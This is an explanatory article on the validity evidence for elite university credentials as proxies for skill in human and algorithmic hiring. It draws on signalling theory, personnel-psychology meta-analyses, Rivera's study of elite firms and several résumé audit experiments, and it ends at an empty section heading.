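# Elite credentials as proxies for skill in hiring models: the validity evidence

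## What a credential can tell an employer, and how its validity is tested

Elite credentials are degrees and other formal qualifications from institutions known for selectivity. A credential here means the qualification together with the institution that awarded it. Employers have long read elite credentials as signs of skill, and many hiring models, the software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants, take them as inputs. They are one kind of prestige marker, a résumé entry whose value comes partly from reputation, such as a selective university, a famous former employer or a costly sport. Employers can't observe skill directly before hiring someone, so a model that takes in the university's name uses it as a proxy feature, an input that stands in for skill. The practice affects more people as screening moves to software. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman,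 Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that roughly 90% of employers now use AI tools to filter and rank candidates, but qualifies it with the word "allegedly".

Two applicants for the same junior analyst job have the same degree subject, the same grades and the same two years of experience, but the first attended a university that turns most people away and the second attended one that admits nearly everybody. The selective university's name may reflect an earlier screening for ability, because its admissions office saw test scores and school records that the employer will never see. The first applicant may also have had better teaching, or richer parents who paid for tutors and then for the tuition. Some of the name's value may come only from its reputation among other employers, who recruit there because everyone else does.

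An employer who wants a good analyst has reason to care about ability and teaching. Family background is a worse reason to hire someone, though it is sometimes a commercial one, as when a bank hopes to profit from a recruit's rich acquaintances. Other employers' opinions are useful only if those employers were well informed. A credential on a résumé combines all of these without showing how much each contributed. *The Big Sort* (MacLeod, Riehl and colleagues, 2017), a study of college graduates in Colombia, represents this mixture in its model, where a graduate's skill is the sum of ability before college and a term for the college attended. The college term covers teaching, classmates and alumni networks, and also traits such as family income and motivation, by which students sort themselves into colleges.

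### Signalling and human capital

According to the signalling account, graduates earn more because their degrees reveal ability they already had. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays a wage before knowing what the worker can produce. In its main example, one kind of worker produces 1 unit and the other produces 2, and education changes neither amount. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive worker *y*, in money, time and effort, but costs the more productive worker only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker gets no education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and the more productive worker gets *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y\** is between 1 and 2, so employers find that workers with *y\** of education are indeed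 the more productive ones. This result depends on the difference in cost. If education cost everyone as little as it costs the more productive worker, everyone would get it, and employers couldn't use it to tell workers apart.

Spence also concluded from this model that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Suppose employers believe that anyone without the required education is certainly of the less productive kind, while those who have it are the same mix as the workforce. If half the workforce is of each kind, the wage is 1.5 with the education and 1 without it. A requirement of 0.4 is then worth meeting for both kinds of worker, so they all meet it, and employers never see an applicant without the education whose work would show that the requirement is uninformative. Spence noted that education in the model can have several dimensions, and listed the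 institution attended as a possible one. That a preference for certain universities has lasted a long time is therefore weak evidence that it is well founded.

Kenneth Arrow, another economist, published a blunter version in the same year. In his model, higher education "contributes in no way to superior economic performance" and only sorts people by ability, passing the result to employers. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the article at length in the Econlib post *What Arrow Said* (2012), including Arrow's caveat that he did not personally believe the extreme version. Arrow thought professional schools and science courses plainly taught useful skills, though he found the case less clear for much of the liberal arts. He also answered the objection that employers soon find out how good their workers are. In a complex production process, he argued, an employer cannot isolate one person's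 contribution and can only relate total output to the numbers of different kinds of workers. This difficulty also matters for testing whether credentials predict performance, because such a test requires someone to measure performance.

In the rival account, human capital, education increases ability and employers pay for the increase. The economist Gary Becker writes in an Econlib essay that economists count schooling and training as capital because they raise earnings, or improve health and habits, over much of a lifetime. Arrow himself pointed out that if college teaches punctuality and getting along with others, that is human capital too. Becker reports that college raises income even after researchers adjust for students' higher IQs and richer, better-educated parents. He recalls that the earnings advantage of American graduates fell from almost 60% in the 1960s to under 50% in the 1970s,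 which led some people to wonder whether degrees were mere "credentials". Such talk vanished, he says, as the advantage climbed past 75% by 1997. But the rise does little to show which account is right, because employers may also come to pay more for a signal.

A natural experiment in Colombia tested whether employers pay only for the screening that universities do at admission. In 2006 the Universidad de Los Andes, the country's top university, cut the coursework for its economics degree by 20% and for its business degree by 14%. Arteaga (2018), in *The effect of human capital on earnings*, found that the size of the entering class, its school-leaving exam scores and its graduation rates stayed the same, yet wages fell by about 16% for economists and 13% for business graduates. If employers had been paying only for screening, wages should not have changed. Los Andes graduates also became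 17 percentage points less likely to get a job at Colombia's central bank. A survey of employers suggested that wages fell because graduates did worse in the recruitment process and ended up in weaker firms.

MacLeod and colleagues used the gradual introduction of national exams for students leaving college, which reached 55 fields of study one after another. They defined a college's reputation as the average admission score of its graduates. If employers use the college's name to guess at individual ability, the name should count for less once graduates can put an exam score of their own on their CVs. It did count for less, and individual ability counted for more. The model behind this prediction gives the weight that a rational employer should place on reputation after observing a worker's output *t* times:

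weight on reputation = *ρ*<sub>R</sub> / (*ρ*<sub>R</sub> + *ρ*<sub>y</sub> + *t* *ρ*<sub>output</sub>)

Each *ρ* is the precision (the inverse of the variance) of one source of information: reputation, the other things the employer sees at hiring, or output on the job. If the three were equally precise, reputation would get half the weight on the day of hiring and a fifth after three observations of output. If a college's name served only as a signal, its effect on wages should therefore shrink over a career. In the Colombian data, however, the link between reputation and earnings grew with experience among graduates with the same admission scores. The researchers could not say why, but they mention that networks may become more valuable with time and that graduates of reputable colleges may join firms that train their staff better.

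In Colombia, a college's name carried information about ability, and its teaching also had value. However, both studies measure wages and hiring, which employers decide, and a prerequisite that carries no information about ability, like the one Spence described, would also raise wages.

### Criterion validity and incremental validity

In personnel psychology, the criterion is the outcome a selection method is meant to predict, such as a supervisor's rating, output or, for doctors, patient survival. Criterion validity is the strength of the relation between a predictor and the criterion. It is usually measured as a correlation, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that the predictor accounts for. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023)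 estimates the validity of general mental ability tests at about 0.31, which means they account for a little under a tenth of the differences in performance.

A credential with some criterion validity may still be of no use to an employer who already has better information. Incremental validity is what a predictor adds to the forecast once the other predictors are already in use. An invented example shows how small it can be. Let prestige of university correlate 0.15 with job performance, let an ability test correlate 0.31 with it, and let prestige and the test correlate 0.40 with each other. With all three variables on a standard scale, the weight on prestige in the best linear forecast is

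(0.15 − 0.31 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) = 0.026 / 0.84 ≈ 0.03

and the same formula with the two predictors exchanged gives the test a weight of about 0.30.

| Predictors in the invented example | Weight on prestige | Weight on test | Performance differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige alone | 0.15 | – | 2.25% |
| Test alone | – | 0.31 | 9.61% |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.30 | 9.69% |

Adding the university's name to the test raises the explained share by 0.08 percentage points. Nearly all of the original 0.15 correlation reflected ability that the test had already measured (0.31 × 0.40 = 0.124). An employer with no test or other information would still do slightly better using the name, which is one reason the practice can look sensible to a firm that has never tried anything else.

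The result depends on the overlap of 0.40. With no overlap, prestige would keep its full weight of 0.15 and the two predictors would explain 11.86%. With an overlap of about 0.48, the weight would be zero, and beyond that it would turn negative. If two applicants then had the same test score, the forecast would be higher for the one from the less famous university. The size of the overlap depends on how thoroughly a country sorts its students. MacLeod and colleagues cite Arcidiacono, Bayer and Hizmo's finding that in the United States a college's identity fully reveals its graduates' scores on a military aptitude test. Their own data show that in Colombia a college's name reveals admission scores only in part.

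### Range restriction and contaminated ratings

The invented example assumes that its three correlations are known for everyone who might apply, but real studies mostly have data on people who already have the job. Range restriction is the distortion of a correlation caused by studying only people who passed a selection. If the people hired vary less on the predictor than the applicants did, the correlation usually shrinks. Under the standard formula, a correlation of 0.31 among applicants falls to about 0.16 among employees whose scores are half as spread out. A firm that recruits only at a dozen famous universities cannot compare their graduates with other people at all, because it employs nobody from anywhere else.

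Researchers can correct for this, but for a long time they corrected too much, as Sackett and colleagues explain. In a predictive study, applicants take a test and researchers collect performance data later. In a concurrent study, current employees take the test. Restriction can be severe in predictive studies but is commonly small in concurrent ones, because the firm never used the test to choose anyone. About 80% of the studies in the standard reviews were concurrent, yet reviewers applied the large correction from predictive studies to all of them. Without that correction, the estimated validity of ability tests drops by 0.20. Oh and colleagues (2023) objected that restriction is absent only if the firm hired at random or if its selection procedures are unrelated to one another. Sackett's group replied that the information needed for a correction is typically missing.

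Sackett and colleagues expect little range restriction in concurrent studies because the predictor under study usually overlaps only partly with the criteria used to hire the employees. That argument applies less well to university names, which are often among those criteria. A firm that selects on prestige may therefore find only a weak correlation between prestige and performance among its employees, even though the correlation could be stronger among its applicants.

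Selection can also erase or reverse a correlation. Suppose a firm accepts average graduates of famous universities but accepts graduates of obscure ones only if they excel in interviews and work samples. Among its employees, those from obscure universities may then perform as well as the others or better, even if prestige and performance go together across all applicants. An analyst who compared only employees would wrongly conclude that a famous university's name is worthless or a bad sign in an applicant. A firm that trains an algorithm on its past hires has the same problem, known as selective labels, because it has no performance data for the applicants it rejected.

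The other source of error is the performance measure. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on testing in the American armed forces, states that a measure of job performance must be accepted as valid, reliable and relevant before anyone can use it to judge an aptitude test. It identifies criterion contamination, in which something other than performance systematically affects the measure, as a main threat. Supervisors' ratings, the usual criterion, are easily contaminated. According to *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, a supervisor's liking for a subordinate and expectations about the subordinate's qualifications greatly influence ratings and make them less accurate.

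A famous university creates expectations about its graduates, and these can contaminate supervisors' ratings. A supervisor who knows where an analyst studied may read the same mediocre report as a lapse by a clever person or as the limit of an ordinary one. Random disagreement between ratings pulls all correlations towards zero, but contamination can push one up. In the invented example, suppose the true correlation between prestige and performance is still 0.15, but supervisors' respect for the name raises the correlation between prestige and their ratings to 0.25. The weight on prestige is then 0.15, about five times what it was, and the two predictors together explain 11.5% of the differences in ratings. Prestige, which was useless before, now seems worth including, although nobody's work has changed. The bias may also run the other way, if supervisors expect more of such graduates and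 mark them down for ordinary work. The remedy is to use raters who do not know the school, or outcomes that nobody has to rate.

### Differential prediction

A credential can forecast well on average and still forecast badly for some people. Differential prediction is the case in which the same score or credential forecasts different performance for different groups. It is distinct from adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for one protected group than for another, which is where discrimination law usually begins. The classic check comes from a 1968 study of three colleges by Cleary. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, write it as a single regression:

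*Y* = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*X* + *β*<sub>2</sub>*M* + *β*<sub>3</sub>*XM* + *e*

*Y* is performance, *X* is the predictor, *M* is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and *e* is the error. If *β*<sub>2</sub> and *β*<sub>3</sub> are both zero, the same line fits both groups. If only *β*<sub>2</sub> differs from zero, the groups have parallel lines at different heights, and an employer who uses a common line will overpredict the performance of one group and underpredict that of the other. If *β*<sub>3</sub> differs from zero, the slopes differ, so the same increase in the predictor goes with a larger increase in predicted performance in one group than in the other.

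Now let *X* be the prestige of an applicant's university and let *M* mark applicants from poor families. There is some reason to expect a difference between poor and rich applicants. MacLeod and colleagues cite Hoxby and Avery's finding that disadvantaged students are less likely to apply to reputable colleges than others of the same ability. An unknown university is therefore weaker evidence of modest ability for a poor applicant than for a rich one, and a model that fits one line to all applicants will tend to underrate those from poor families.

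A credential can mean different things for two groups of equal ability. Spence ran his model for men and women who did not differ in productivity or in the cost of education. Because employers read each group's education separately, the two groups can settle at different requirements, for instance 1.1 units for men and 1.9 for women. A productive woman then needs more education than an equally productive man to earn the same wage. Employers would assume that a woman who stopped at 1.1 was unproductive. Since no woman finds it worthwhile to stop there, employers never see the evidence that would correct this belief.

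Researchers dispute how often differential prediction occurs in practice, at least for tests. Most older studies found small differences in intercepts and none in slopes, with tests overpredicting the performance of Black students. Aguinis and colleagues challenged this in 2010. Using almost 16 billion simulated samples, they concluded that the Cleary procedure is itself biased: it tends to miss differences in slope and to find intercept differences in favour of underrepresented groups where there may be none. Dahlke and Sackett defended the older view in 2022 with a new index. Aguinis and Culpepper then compared 29,734 Black with 304,372 White college students and reported differences in both slopes and intercepts. Their study used admission tests and school grades to predict college grades, so it doesn't show how well university names predict performance at work for different groups. The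 same equation can be applied to that question, but its main weakness remains, because using it assumes that *Y* measures performance accurately. If supervisors underrate one group, the regression lines will reflect that bias.

### Three questions about a feature in a hiring model

All of this applies to human recruiters as much as to software. A hiring model adds a complication because its developers fit it to past cases to predict a training label, the outcome recorded in the data. That label may be a performance rating, but it may also be "received an offer" or "passed the first interview". It takes separate tests to establish whether the model uses the university's name, whether the name improves its predictions, and whether those predictions concern performance.

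In a simple linear model, the weight on a university's name shows whether the model uses it. For more complicated models, attribution methods divide an applicant's score among the inputs. Both weights and attributions are hard to interpret when inputs overlap, because credit shared by related inputs can be assigned to any of them. A more direct test is to replace the university on an otherwise identical résumé and see whether the score changes. Castleman and colleagues build similar résumé pairs. They generate a résumé that meets the requirements of a real job posting, then either add or remove qualifications or change only signals of race and gender. They define a valid screener as one that picks the better-qualified candidate in the first kind of pair and does not choose between the candidates in the second.

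That design requires deciding in advance which attributes are relevant to the job. Technical skills count as relevant, and an applicant's name does not. Whether the university's name is relevant is the point in dispute, and swapping attributes cannot settle it. The term "criterion validity" can also mislead. Castleman and colleagues use it for the share of pairs in which a model picks the résumé they constructed to be better, but in personnel psychology it requires data on job performance. Castleman and colleagues warn that a high score on their measures is necessary but not sufficient for validity in the real world.

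Developers test whether a university's name improves prediction of the training label by training one version of the model with the name and another without it, then comparing the two on applicants who were not in the training data. Retraining is necessary because a model trained with university names may do badly when the name is simply left blank, for reasons unrelated to how informative the name is. The comparison uses new applicants because almost any extra feature improves the fit to the training data. This test is the machine-learning counterpart of incremental validity, with the label in place of the criterion.

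Only a validation study can show whether the label measures job performance. Researchers have to follow people into the job, measure their performance in a way that isn't biased by which university they attended, and compare the results with the model's scores and the university's name. Ideally, some of these people were hired despite low scores, since otherwise the sample would again have a restricted range.

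A feature can easily pass the first two tests and have no bearing on performance. If a firm's recruiters interview every applicant from five universities and nobody else, a model trained to predict who gets an interview will rely almost entirely on the university's name, and its accuracy on new applicants will collapse if the name is removed. Both results would be the same whether graduates of the five universities were the best analysts in the country, no better than anyone else, or worse, because the data record only the recruiters' rule and not performance. Castleman and colleagues similarly criticize earlier audits of language models for counting agreement with human ratings or past hires as accuracy, even though human recruiters may also decide badly.

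### When the employer deletes the name

If an employer removes the university from the data so that it won't count, the model can often recover it from other features. Graduates of famous universities have tended to do internships at particular firms, live in particular postcodes and play particular sports, and a model retrained without the university will shift weight to these features. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a linear model gives ten points for a prestigious university and none for rowing, and that 80% of the applicants who list rowing went to such a university, against 20% of those who don't list it. If the developers delete the university and retrain with rowing as the only related feature, rowing gets 10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 6 points. With the internship and postcode added, the remaining features together may reproduce most of the original ten. An auditor can check how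 much information about the university remains by training a second model to predict it from the other features.

When a model can infer the university from other features, the remove-and-retrain test is also harder to interpret. If accuracy holds up after the university's name is deleted, the name may have been useless, or features such as rowing and postcode may have replaced it. Deleting those features as well removes any other useful information they carry. For example, an internship in the same line of work can hint at which university an applicant attended, but it also gives them some experience of the job.

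## How elite firms screen by university

Top law firms, investment banks and management consultancies commonly recruit from only a handful of universities. Between 2006 and 2008, the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at such firms, 40 in each industry. They ranged from partners and managing directors to the mid-level staff who read résumés. Rivera also spent nine months as an unpaid "recruiting intern" at one firm, where she shadowed recruiters, questioned interviewers right after they met candidates, and sat in on the meetings where they chose whom to hire. Her main account of credentials is *Ivies, Extracurriculars, and Exclusion* (2011), which Bryan Caplan quotes at length in *How Elite Firms Hire* (2011).

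The jobs put recent graduates in the top 10% of American household incomes, according to a second article from the study, Rivera's *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012). A famous university helped people get into a firm, but starting salaries within a firm did not depend on a recruit's university or grades.

### Target schools

These firms hired most of their new professionals through annual campus recruitment programmes. Each firm chose a set of universities, usually from national prestige rankings, where it accepted résumés and held interviews. Any student on those campuses could apply, but Rivera describes the competition as largely closed to everyone else. A manager at a top investment bank said that a résumé from a university off the list "pretty much goes into a black hole", a remark reprinted by TaxProf Blog in *Only Graduates of 'Top 5' Schools Land the Best Jobs*.

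Recruiting only from a list of selective universities saves money. If one student in five at a selective university would make a good analyst, compared with one in twenty at an ordinary one, a recruiter would expect to read five résumés to find a good analyst at the selective university and twenty at the ordinary one. This is a reason to visit only the selective university, even if the good analysts at both are equally good. But the saving depends on the two shares, which are hypothetical here, and a firm that recruits only from its list doesn't know the share at other universities.

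Firms' lists also overlap. Boston University's *Rhetoric or Reality?* describes a 2024 study in which Kristen Tzoc and Neha Gondal mapped recruitment partnerships between schools and firms. They found that some organizations formed a well-connected core while others on the periphery had few links, and that the most reputable schools and firms had many links with one another.

Some employers later recruited more widely under the slogan "talent is everywhere", but Fortune (2026) reports that this has gone out of style. Most firms now recruit at about 30 of some 4,000 colleges, looking first at elite ones and then at those near their offices. Recruiters cited the cost of visiting campuses across the country, and many companies no longer treat diversity as a priority. Another reason is that AI-written résumés look so alike that some recruiters rely on the university's name to tell applicants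 apart. This fits the formula for a rational employer's weight on reputation, which rises as the other information becomes less precise.

### The résumé screen

Even at a target school, evaluators had to reject most applicants. They read résumés on top of full-time client work, often on trains, in taxis or late at night, and reported spending between ten seconds and four minutes on each. Only about 15% said they looked at cover letters. Most firms had no standard scoring scheme, so evaluators went down the page looking for whatever they personally considered the best signals. In the passages that Caplan quotes, roughly a third of evaluators did not use the university's prestige. Those who had attended top universities themselves were more likely to use it.

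Evaluators drew a sharp line below about four "super-elite" universities. The University of Michigan and Berkeley, both highly regarded public universities, did not count as prestigious. For law firms, the super-elite were the law schools at Yale, Harvard, Stanford and, to a lesser extent, Columbia, according to ABA Journal's *Why Annulkah Can't Get a BigLaw Job*. Evaluators valued these schools for their admissions process rather than their teaching, which they tended to find "too abstract" or even "useless". They thought lesser institutions gave more practical training, but reasoned that a more prestigious school had a higher bar for entry and therefore smarter students. This is close to the pure signalling account of education, except that these employers thought elite teaching was, if anything, worse preparation for the job.

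Many evaluators also saw attending a less famous university as a sign of a character flaw. They assumed that students go to the best school that accepts them, so anyone who had chosen to go elsewhere seemed to lack judgement or foresight. One lawyer said that students who balk at the price of a better school "should be smart enough to invest in their future". In a seminar for would-be corporate lawyers, the speaker recommended that anyone who had picked a less prestigious school because it offered a full scholarship should say so prominently on the résumé. The evaluators' assumption is especially unreliable for poor applicants, given Hoxby and Avery's finding about who applies to reputable colleges.

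Employers gave much less weight to what students did after admission. They attributed superior cognitive, cultural and moral qualities to people admitted to a super-elite university, regardless of how they performed there, according to the abstract of Rivera's article reprinted on TaxProf Blog. Employers used grades mostly as a minimum requirement. Most evaluators did not think that grades measured intelligence, but used them to rank candidates from the same school and to judge how well someone worked or coped with stress.

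Several lawyers told Rivera that their firms lacked diversity because so few black law students had good grades. About halfway through the study, she therefore began showing interviewees the résumé of "Annulkah", an invented candidate with near-perfect grades from a lower-tier college and a lower-tier law school. Annulkah was active in her law school's Black Students' Alliance and had directly relevant experience as a paralegal. She did badly because the evaluators wondered why she hadn't got into a better law school.

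Another invented candidate, Julia, had a degree from Yale Law School. One lawyer said he would choose her even though he believed she would not enjoy the work and would probably quit within two years. He thought she might one day be a judge, a politician or a client, and could then help the firm. Hiring her for this reason may be good business, but the offer would be based on her possible future connections rather than her work at the firm.

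### Extracurricular activities

Admission to a super-elite university was not enough to pass the résumé screen. Firms also compared applicants' extracurricular activities, much as universities do at admission. Evaluators believed that people with strong outside "passions" had better social skills and would make more enjoyable colleagues, and feared that applicants without them would be "corporate drones". They valued investment and consulting clubs less than hobbies unrelated to the work, because they suspected applicants of joining the clubs to impress recruiters.

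The hobby also had to be exceptional. Evaluators preferred varsity athletes, ideally national or Olympic champions, to students who played casually on campus, and people who had climbed Everest or Kilimanjaro to ordinary hikers. Students who had spent their free time in paid jobs got some credit for their work ethic but lost more for lacking "interestingness". Rivera argues in her book *Pedigree* that such preferences favour applicants from richer families, because acquiring the right accomplishments takes money and connections.

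Shared interests mattered again at the interview, which hiring committees usually weighed more heavily than the résumé. The interviewers were working professionals who had minimal training for the role and might later share an office with the candidate. Law firms relied entirely on informal conversation, and banks added some basic questions about finance. Only consulting firms set a substantial task, a business problem that candidates discussed for 20 to 30 minutes. Rivera found that employers wanted people whose leisure pursuits, experiences and manner resembled their own, and that they often gave this more weight than concerns about productivity.

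Rivera observed only one firm and elsewhere relied on what evaluators told her about their own decisions. People often can't say accurately how much weight they gave to a university or a sport, so her study is better evidence of how evaluators reasoned than of how much each factor affected their decisions. Experiments can measure these effects by changing one feature of a résumé at a time.

### Social class in applications to law firms

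In a résumé audit, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the features under study, then compare callback rates. Rivera and Tilcsik (2016), in *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, used this method to test signals of social class. They sent 316 applications to large American law firms for summer positions, which often lead to full-time offers. The applicants from richer backgrounds listed sailing, polo and classical music. The others listed track and field, pick-up soccer and country music, along with an award for athletes on financial aid.

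ABA Journal's *Like polo and sailing?* reports that 13 of the 22 invitations went to the higher-class man, three to the higher-class woman, five to the lower-class woman and one to the lower-class man. The higher-class man's callback rate was 16.25%, against 1.3% for the lower-class man. The differences among the other three applicants were not statistically significant, according to HuffPost's *Well-Off White Men Are 3 Times More Likely Than Women*, so the experiment can't show that a privileged background hurt women.

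To find out why class helped only men, researchers surveyed 210 practising lawyers and interviewed 20 attorneys responsible for hiring (*Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs*, Contexts). Lawyers saw both the higher-class man and the higher-class woman as better fits with the firms' culture and clients, but they doubted that the woman was committed to a demanding full-time career, which cancelled her advantage. How much a prestige marker helps can therefore depend on the applicant's gender.

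### What employers reward at an elite university

A callback is an imperfect measure of preference, because an employer may ignore a strong applicant who seems unlikely to take the job. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, avoided this problem by asking employers to rate their interest in hiring each candidate from 1 to 10, assuming the candidate would accept, and to rate the chance of acceptance separately. They recruited 72 employers who hired graduates of the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), and each rated 40 résumés, which produced 2,880 ratings. The employers knew the résumés were invented, so the study deceived no one. In return, each employer received the résumés of ten real Penn students selected using that employer's ratings, so careless ratings would have brought a less useful set of students.

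| Feature of the résumé | Change in hiring interest (points) | Equivalent in grade points |
|---|---|---|
| One more grade point, e.g. 4.0 instead of 3.0 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| Prestigious instead of ordinary internship | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary internship in the previous summer as well | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Job such as barista or cashier in the previous summer | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Neither the last figure nor the effect of listing four extra programming and statistics tools was distinguishable from zero. Kessler and colleagues point out that this may disadvantage students who can't afford an unpaid summer.

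Grades mattered a lot in this experiment, which is compatible with Rivera's findings, because her evaluators used grades to compare candidates from the same school and all the candidates here came from Penn. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of the university's name. The closest comparison was between schools within Penn, where a degree from the Wharton business school or the engineering school was worth about 0.18 grade points more than one from the arts college, though the subject of study also differed. The researchers counted an internship as prestigious if the firm hired many Penn graduates, but they varied the job title and work description along with the firm, so employers who preferred these internships may have been responding partly to better experience.

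### Experiments on the university's name

Michael Gaddis sent pairs of fictitious applications to 1,008 job openings in three American metropolitan regions, varying the selectivity of the university and the applicant's race and sex. Mihut (2021), in *Does prestige lead to discrimination in the labor market?*, reports that employers called back 10% of the applicants from prestigious universities and 6.4% of the others. An elite degree improved an applicant's chances but did not eliminate racial discrimination. In Britain, Michelle Jackson applied to 2,560 companies and found a difference in the same direction, but had too few callbacks for a statistical test.

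Mihut designed an experiment that varied how well the applicant's skills suited the job, because neither of the other two had. She sent 2,400 applications to 1,200 entry-level openings in accounting and information technology in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each employer received one résumé that met most of the usual requirements and one that did not, and Mihut assigned the university and the applicant's sex at random. Employers called back 19.1% of the well-matched applicants and 3.9% of the poorly matched ones. University prestige had no statistically significant effect on callbacks.

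In Mihut's study, the callback rate for closely matched applicants was almost five times that for poorly matched ones. Mihut reports that a close match made a callback 79% more likely, but this understates the result. The figure comes from an odds ratio of about 0.21, which means that the odds of a callback were 79% lower for a poor match than for a close one.

| Experiment | More prestigious university | Less prestigious university | Ratio |
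|---|---|---|---|
| Gaddis, United States | 10% | 6.4% | 1.6 |
| Jackson, Britain | 2.1% | 0.8% | 2.6 |
| Mihut, close skills match | 19.2% | 19.0% | 1.0 |
| Mihut, poor skills match | 4.8% | 3.0% | 1.6 |

Chance could explain some of the disagreement. If each university appeared on about 600 of the well-matched résumés, the margin of error on the difference in their callback rates is about 4.5 percentage points. Mihut's result is therefore compatible with a gap of 3.6 points, the size that Gaddis found, but not with a 1.6-fold advantage, which would have raised the callback rate from 19% to about 30%. Among poorly matched applicants, the ratio was the same as in Gaddis's experiment, but it is based on fewer than 50 callbacks.

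The occupations probably matter more. Accounting and information technology have fairly definite entry requirements, and a well-matched résumé shows directly that the applicant meets them. The university's name then adds little information, as it did when Colombian graduates could put their own exam scores on their CVs. Rivera's evaluators were looking for general cleverness and agreeable company, for which a résumé gives only weak evidence, and had no list of specific skills to check. Mihut suggests that prestige may matter more in less skill-intensive work, and accepts that it matters for elite jobs.

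Mihut's experiment left out Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge, partly because some of them offer no accounting degree. Her prestigious American university was in the national top 40, and the less prestigious one had appeared in a global ranking, so an evaluator who dismisses Berkeley might well have treated them the same. Mihut also applied to jobs advertised online, whereas the firms in Rivera's study filled most positions on campus. A researcher can't measure callbacks from a firm that accepts résumés only at its target schools, so audits tend to miss the employers who screen most heavily by university.

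### How preferences become training labels

A firm that wants to automate its screening usually has an archive of past applications and recruiters' decisions on them. If developers train a model to predict those decisions, the recruiters' preferences become its training labels. Kessler and colleagues in effect offered employers such a system, promising in their invitation that a "newly developed machine-learning algorithm" would use the employers' evaluations to pick out suitable students.

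The average ratings in that experiment show what a simple model would learn. Take a student with a grade average of 3.5, a prestigious internship last summer and an ordinary one the summer before. Another has a perfect 4.0, an ordinary internship last summer and a job as a cashier the summer before. Leaving out everything the two have in common, a linear model with the weights that Kessler and colleagues estimated would score them as follows:

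first student: 2.196 × 3.5 + 0.897 + 0.466 ≈ 9.05

second student: 2.196 × 4.0 + 0.154 ≈ 8.94

The second student comes out slightly behind despite having the best possible grades. The model would accurately reflect what these employers prefer. But neither the ratings nor the callbacks in the other experiments can show whether the preference is justified, because the applicants were invented and there is no work to compare. An archive of real applicants has the same gap if it records only interviews and offers, and it would list Julia, for instance, as a success.

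Callbacks also reflect employers' guesses about applicants. The employers at Penn thought that white women were less likely than white men to accept an offer. If recruiters act on such guesses, a model trained on callbacks will learn to score women lower, even where recruiters are equally keen to hire women and men. The problem of selective labels is extreme for applicants from outside the target schools, who hardly appear in the archive.

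Automation can also make a preference more uniform. At the firms Rivera studied, an applicant from a less prestigious school had some chance of reaching an evaluator who ignored prestige. A model trained on all the evaluators' decisions applies their average penalty to every such applicant. Evaluators who ignored prestige let through people whom their colleagues would have rejected, and if the developer also has data on later outcomes, an algorithm can sometimes use these cases to correct biased labels. Once the same model screens every résumé, the firm no longer gets such cases unless it deliberately interviews some applicants with low scores.

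## Does university rank predict performance? Selection research and a study of 294 universities

Whether employers are right to prefer famous universities depends on how well graduates perform on the job. Personnel psychologists have gathered data on job performance for about a century, and they use meta-analyses to average many studies of the same predictor. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the best-known summary of these meta-analyses in 1998. Sackett and colleagues have since lowered many of its figures, though other psychologists dispute the change.

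| Predictor | Validity, 1998 | Revised validity | Low-end validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
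| Years of education | 0.10 | – | – |

Validity varies between jobs and firms, and in about nine settings out of ten it exceeds the value in the last column. In a structured interview, all candidates get the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a common scale. A work sample is a task taken from the job. Biodata are questionnaires about a person's past, and "empirically keyed" means that the weights on the answers come from data on who performed well. Of the methods in the table, empirically keyed biodata are therefore the most similar to a hiring model that reads résumés, if the model was trained on performance rather than on recruiters' decisions.

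### Education, grades and experience

In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, years of education correlated 0.10 with job performance, accounting for 1% of the differences in performance. Adding years of education to an ability test raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.52. Prior work experience is also a weak predictor. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues combined 81 samples in 2019 and found that experience acquired before joining a firm correlated 0.06 with performance there.

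Grades have a better record of predicting job performance. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Philip Roth and colleagues found an average raw correlation of 0.16 between the two, which rose into the 0.30s after corrections. One correction allows for random error in the performance ratings. If two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate 0.60, for example, the corrected figure is 0.16/√0.60, or about 0.21. Much of the remaining increase comes from correcting for range restriction, the kind of adjustment that is now in dispute.

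None of these figures measures the value of a famous university. A four-year degree counts as the same amount of education whether it comes from Yale or an unselective local college. Grades compare students mainly with others on the same campus, and they reflect work habits as well as ability. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites a meta-analysis in which ability and conscientiousness were both strong predictors of grades. Prestige reflects an admissions decision made before the student attended any classes. Schmidt and Hunter included handwriting analysis, with a validity of 0.02, but neither their table nor the revised one has a row for prestige.

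All graduates of a university share its name, which limits how well the name can predict any one graduate's performance. Suppose that a quarter of the variance in graduates' ability lies between universities and the rest lies among students at the same university. Knowing every university's average ability would then give an employer a predictor that correlates √0.25 = 0.5 with individual ability. If ability correlates 0.31 with performance, and the name is related to performance only through ability, the name's validity is 0.5 × 0.31, or about 0.16. Better teaching at some universities could raise that figure. But an employer who gives applicants an ability test gets a validity of 0.31.

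### The dispute over range restriction

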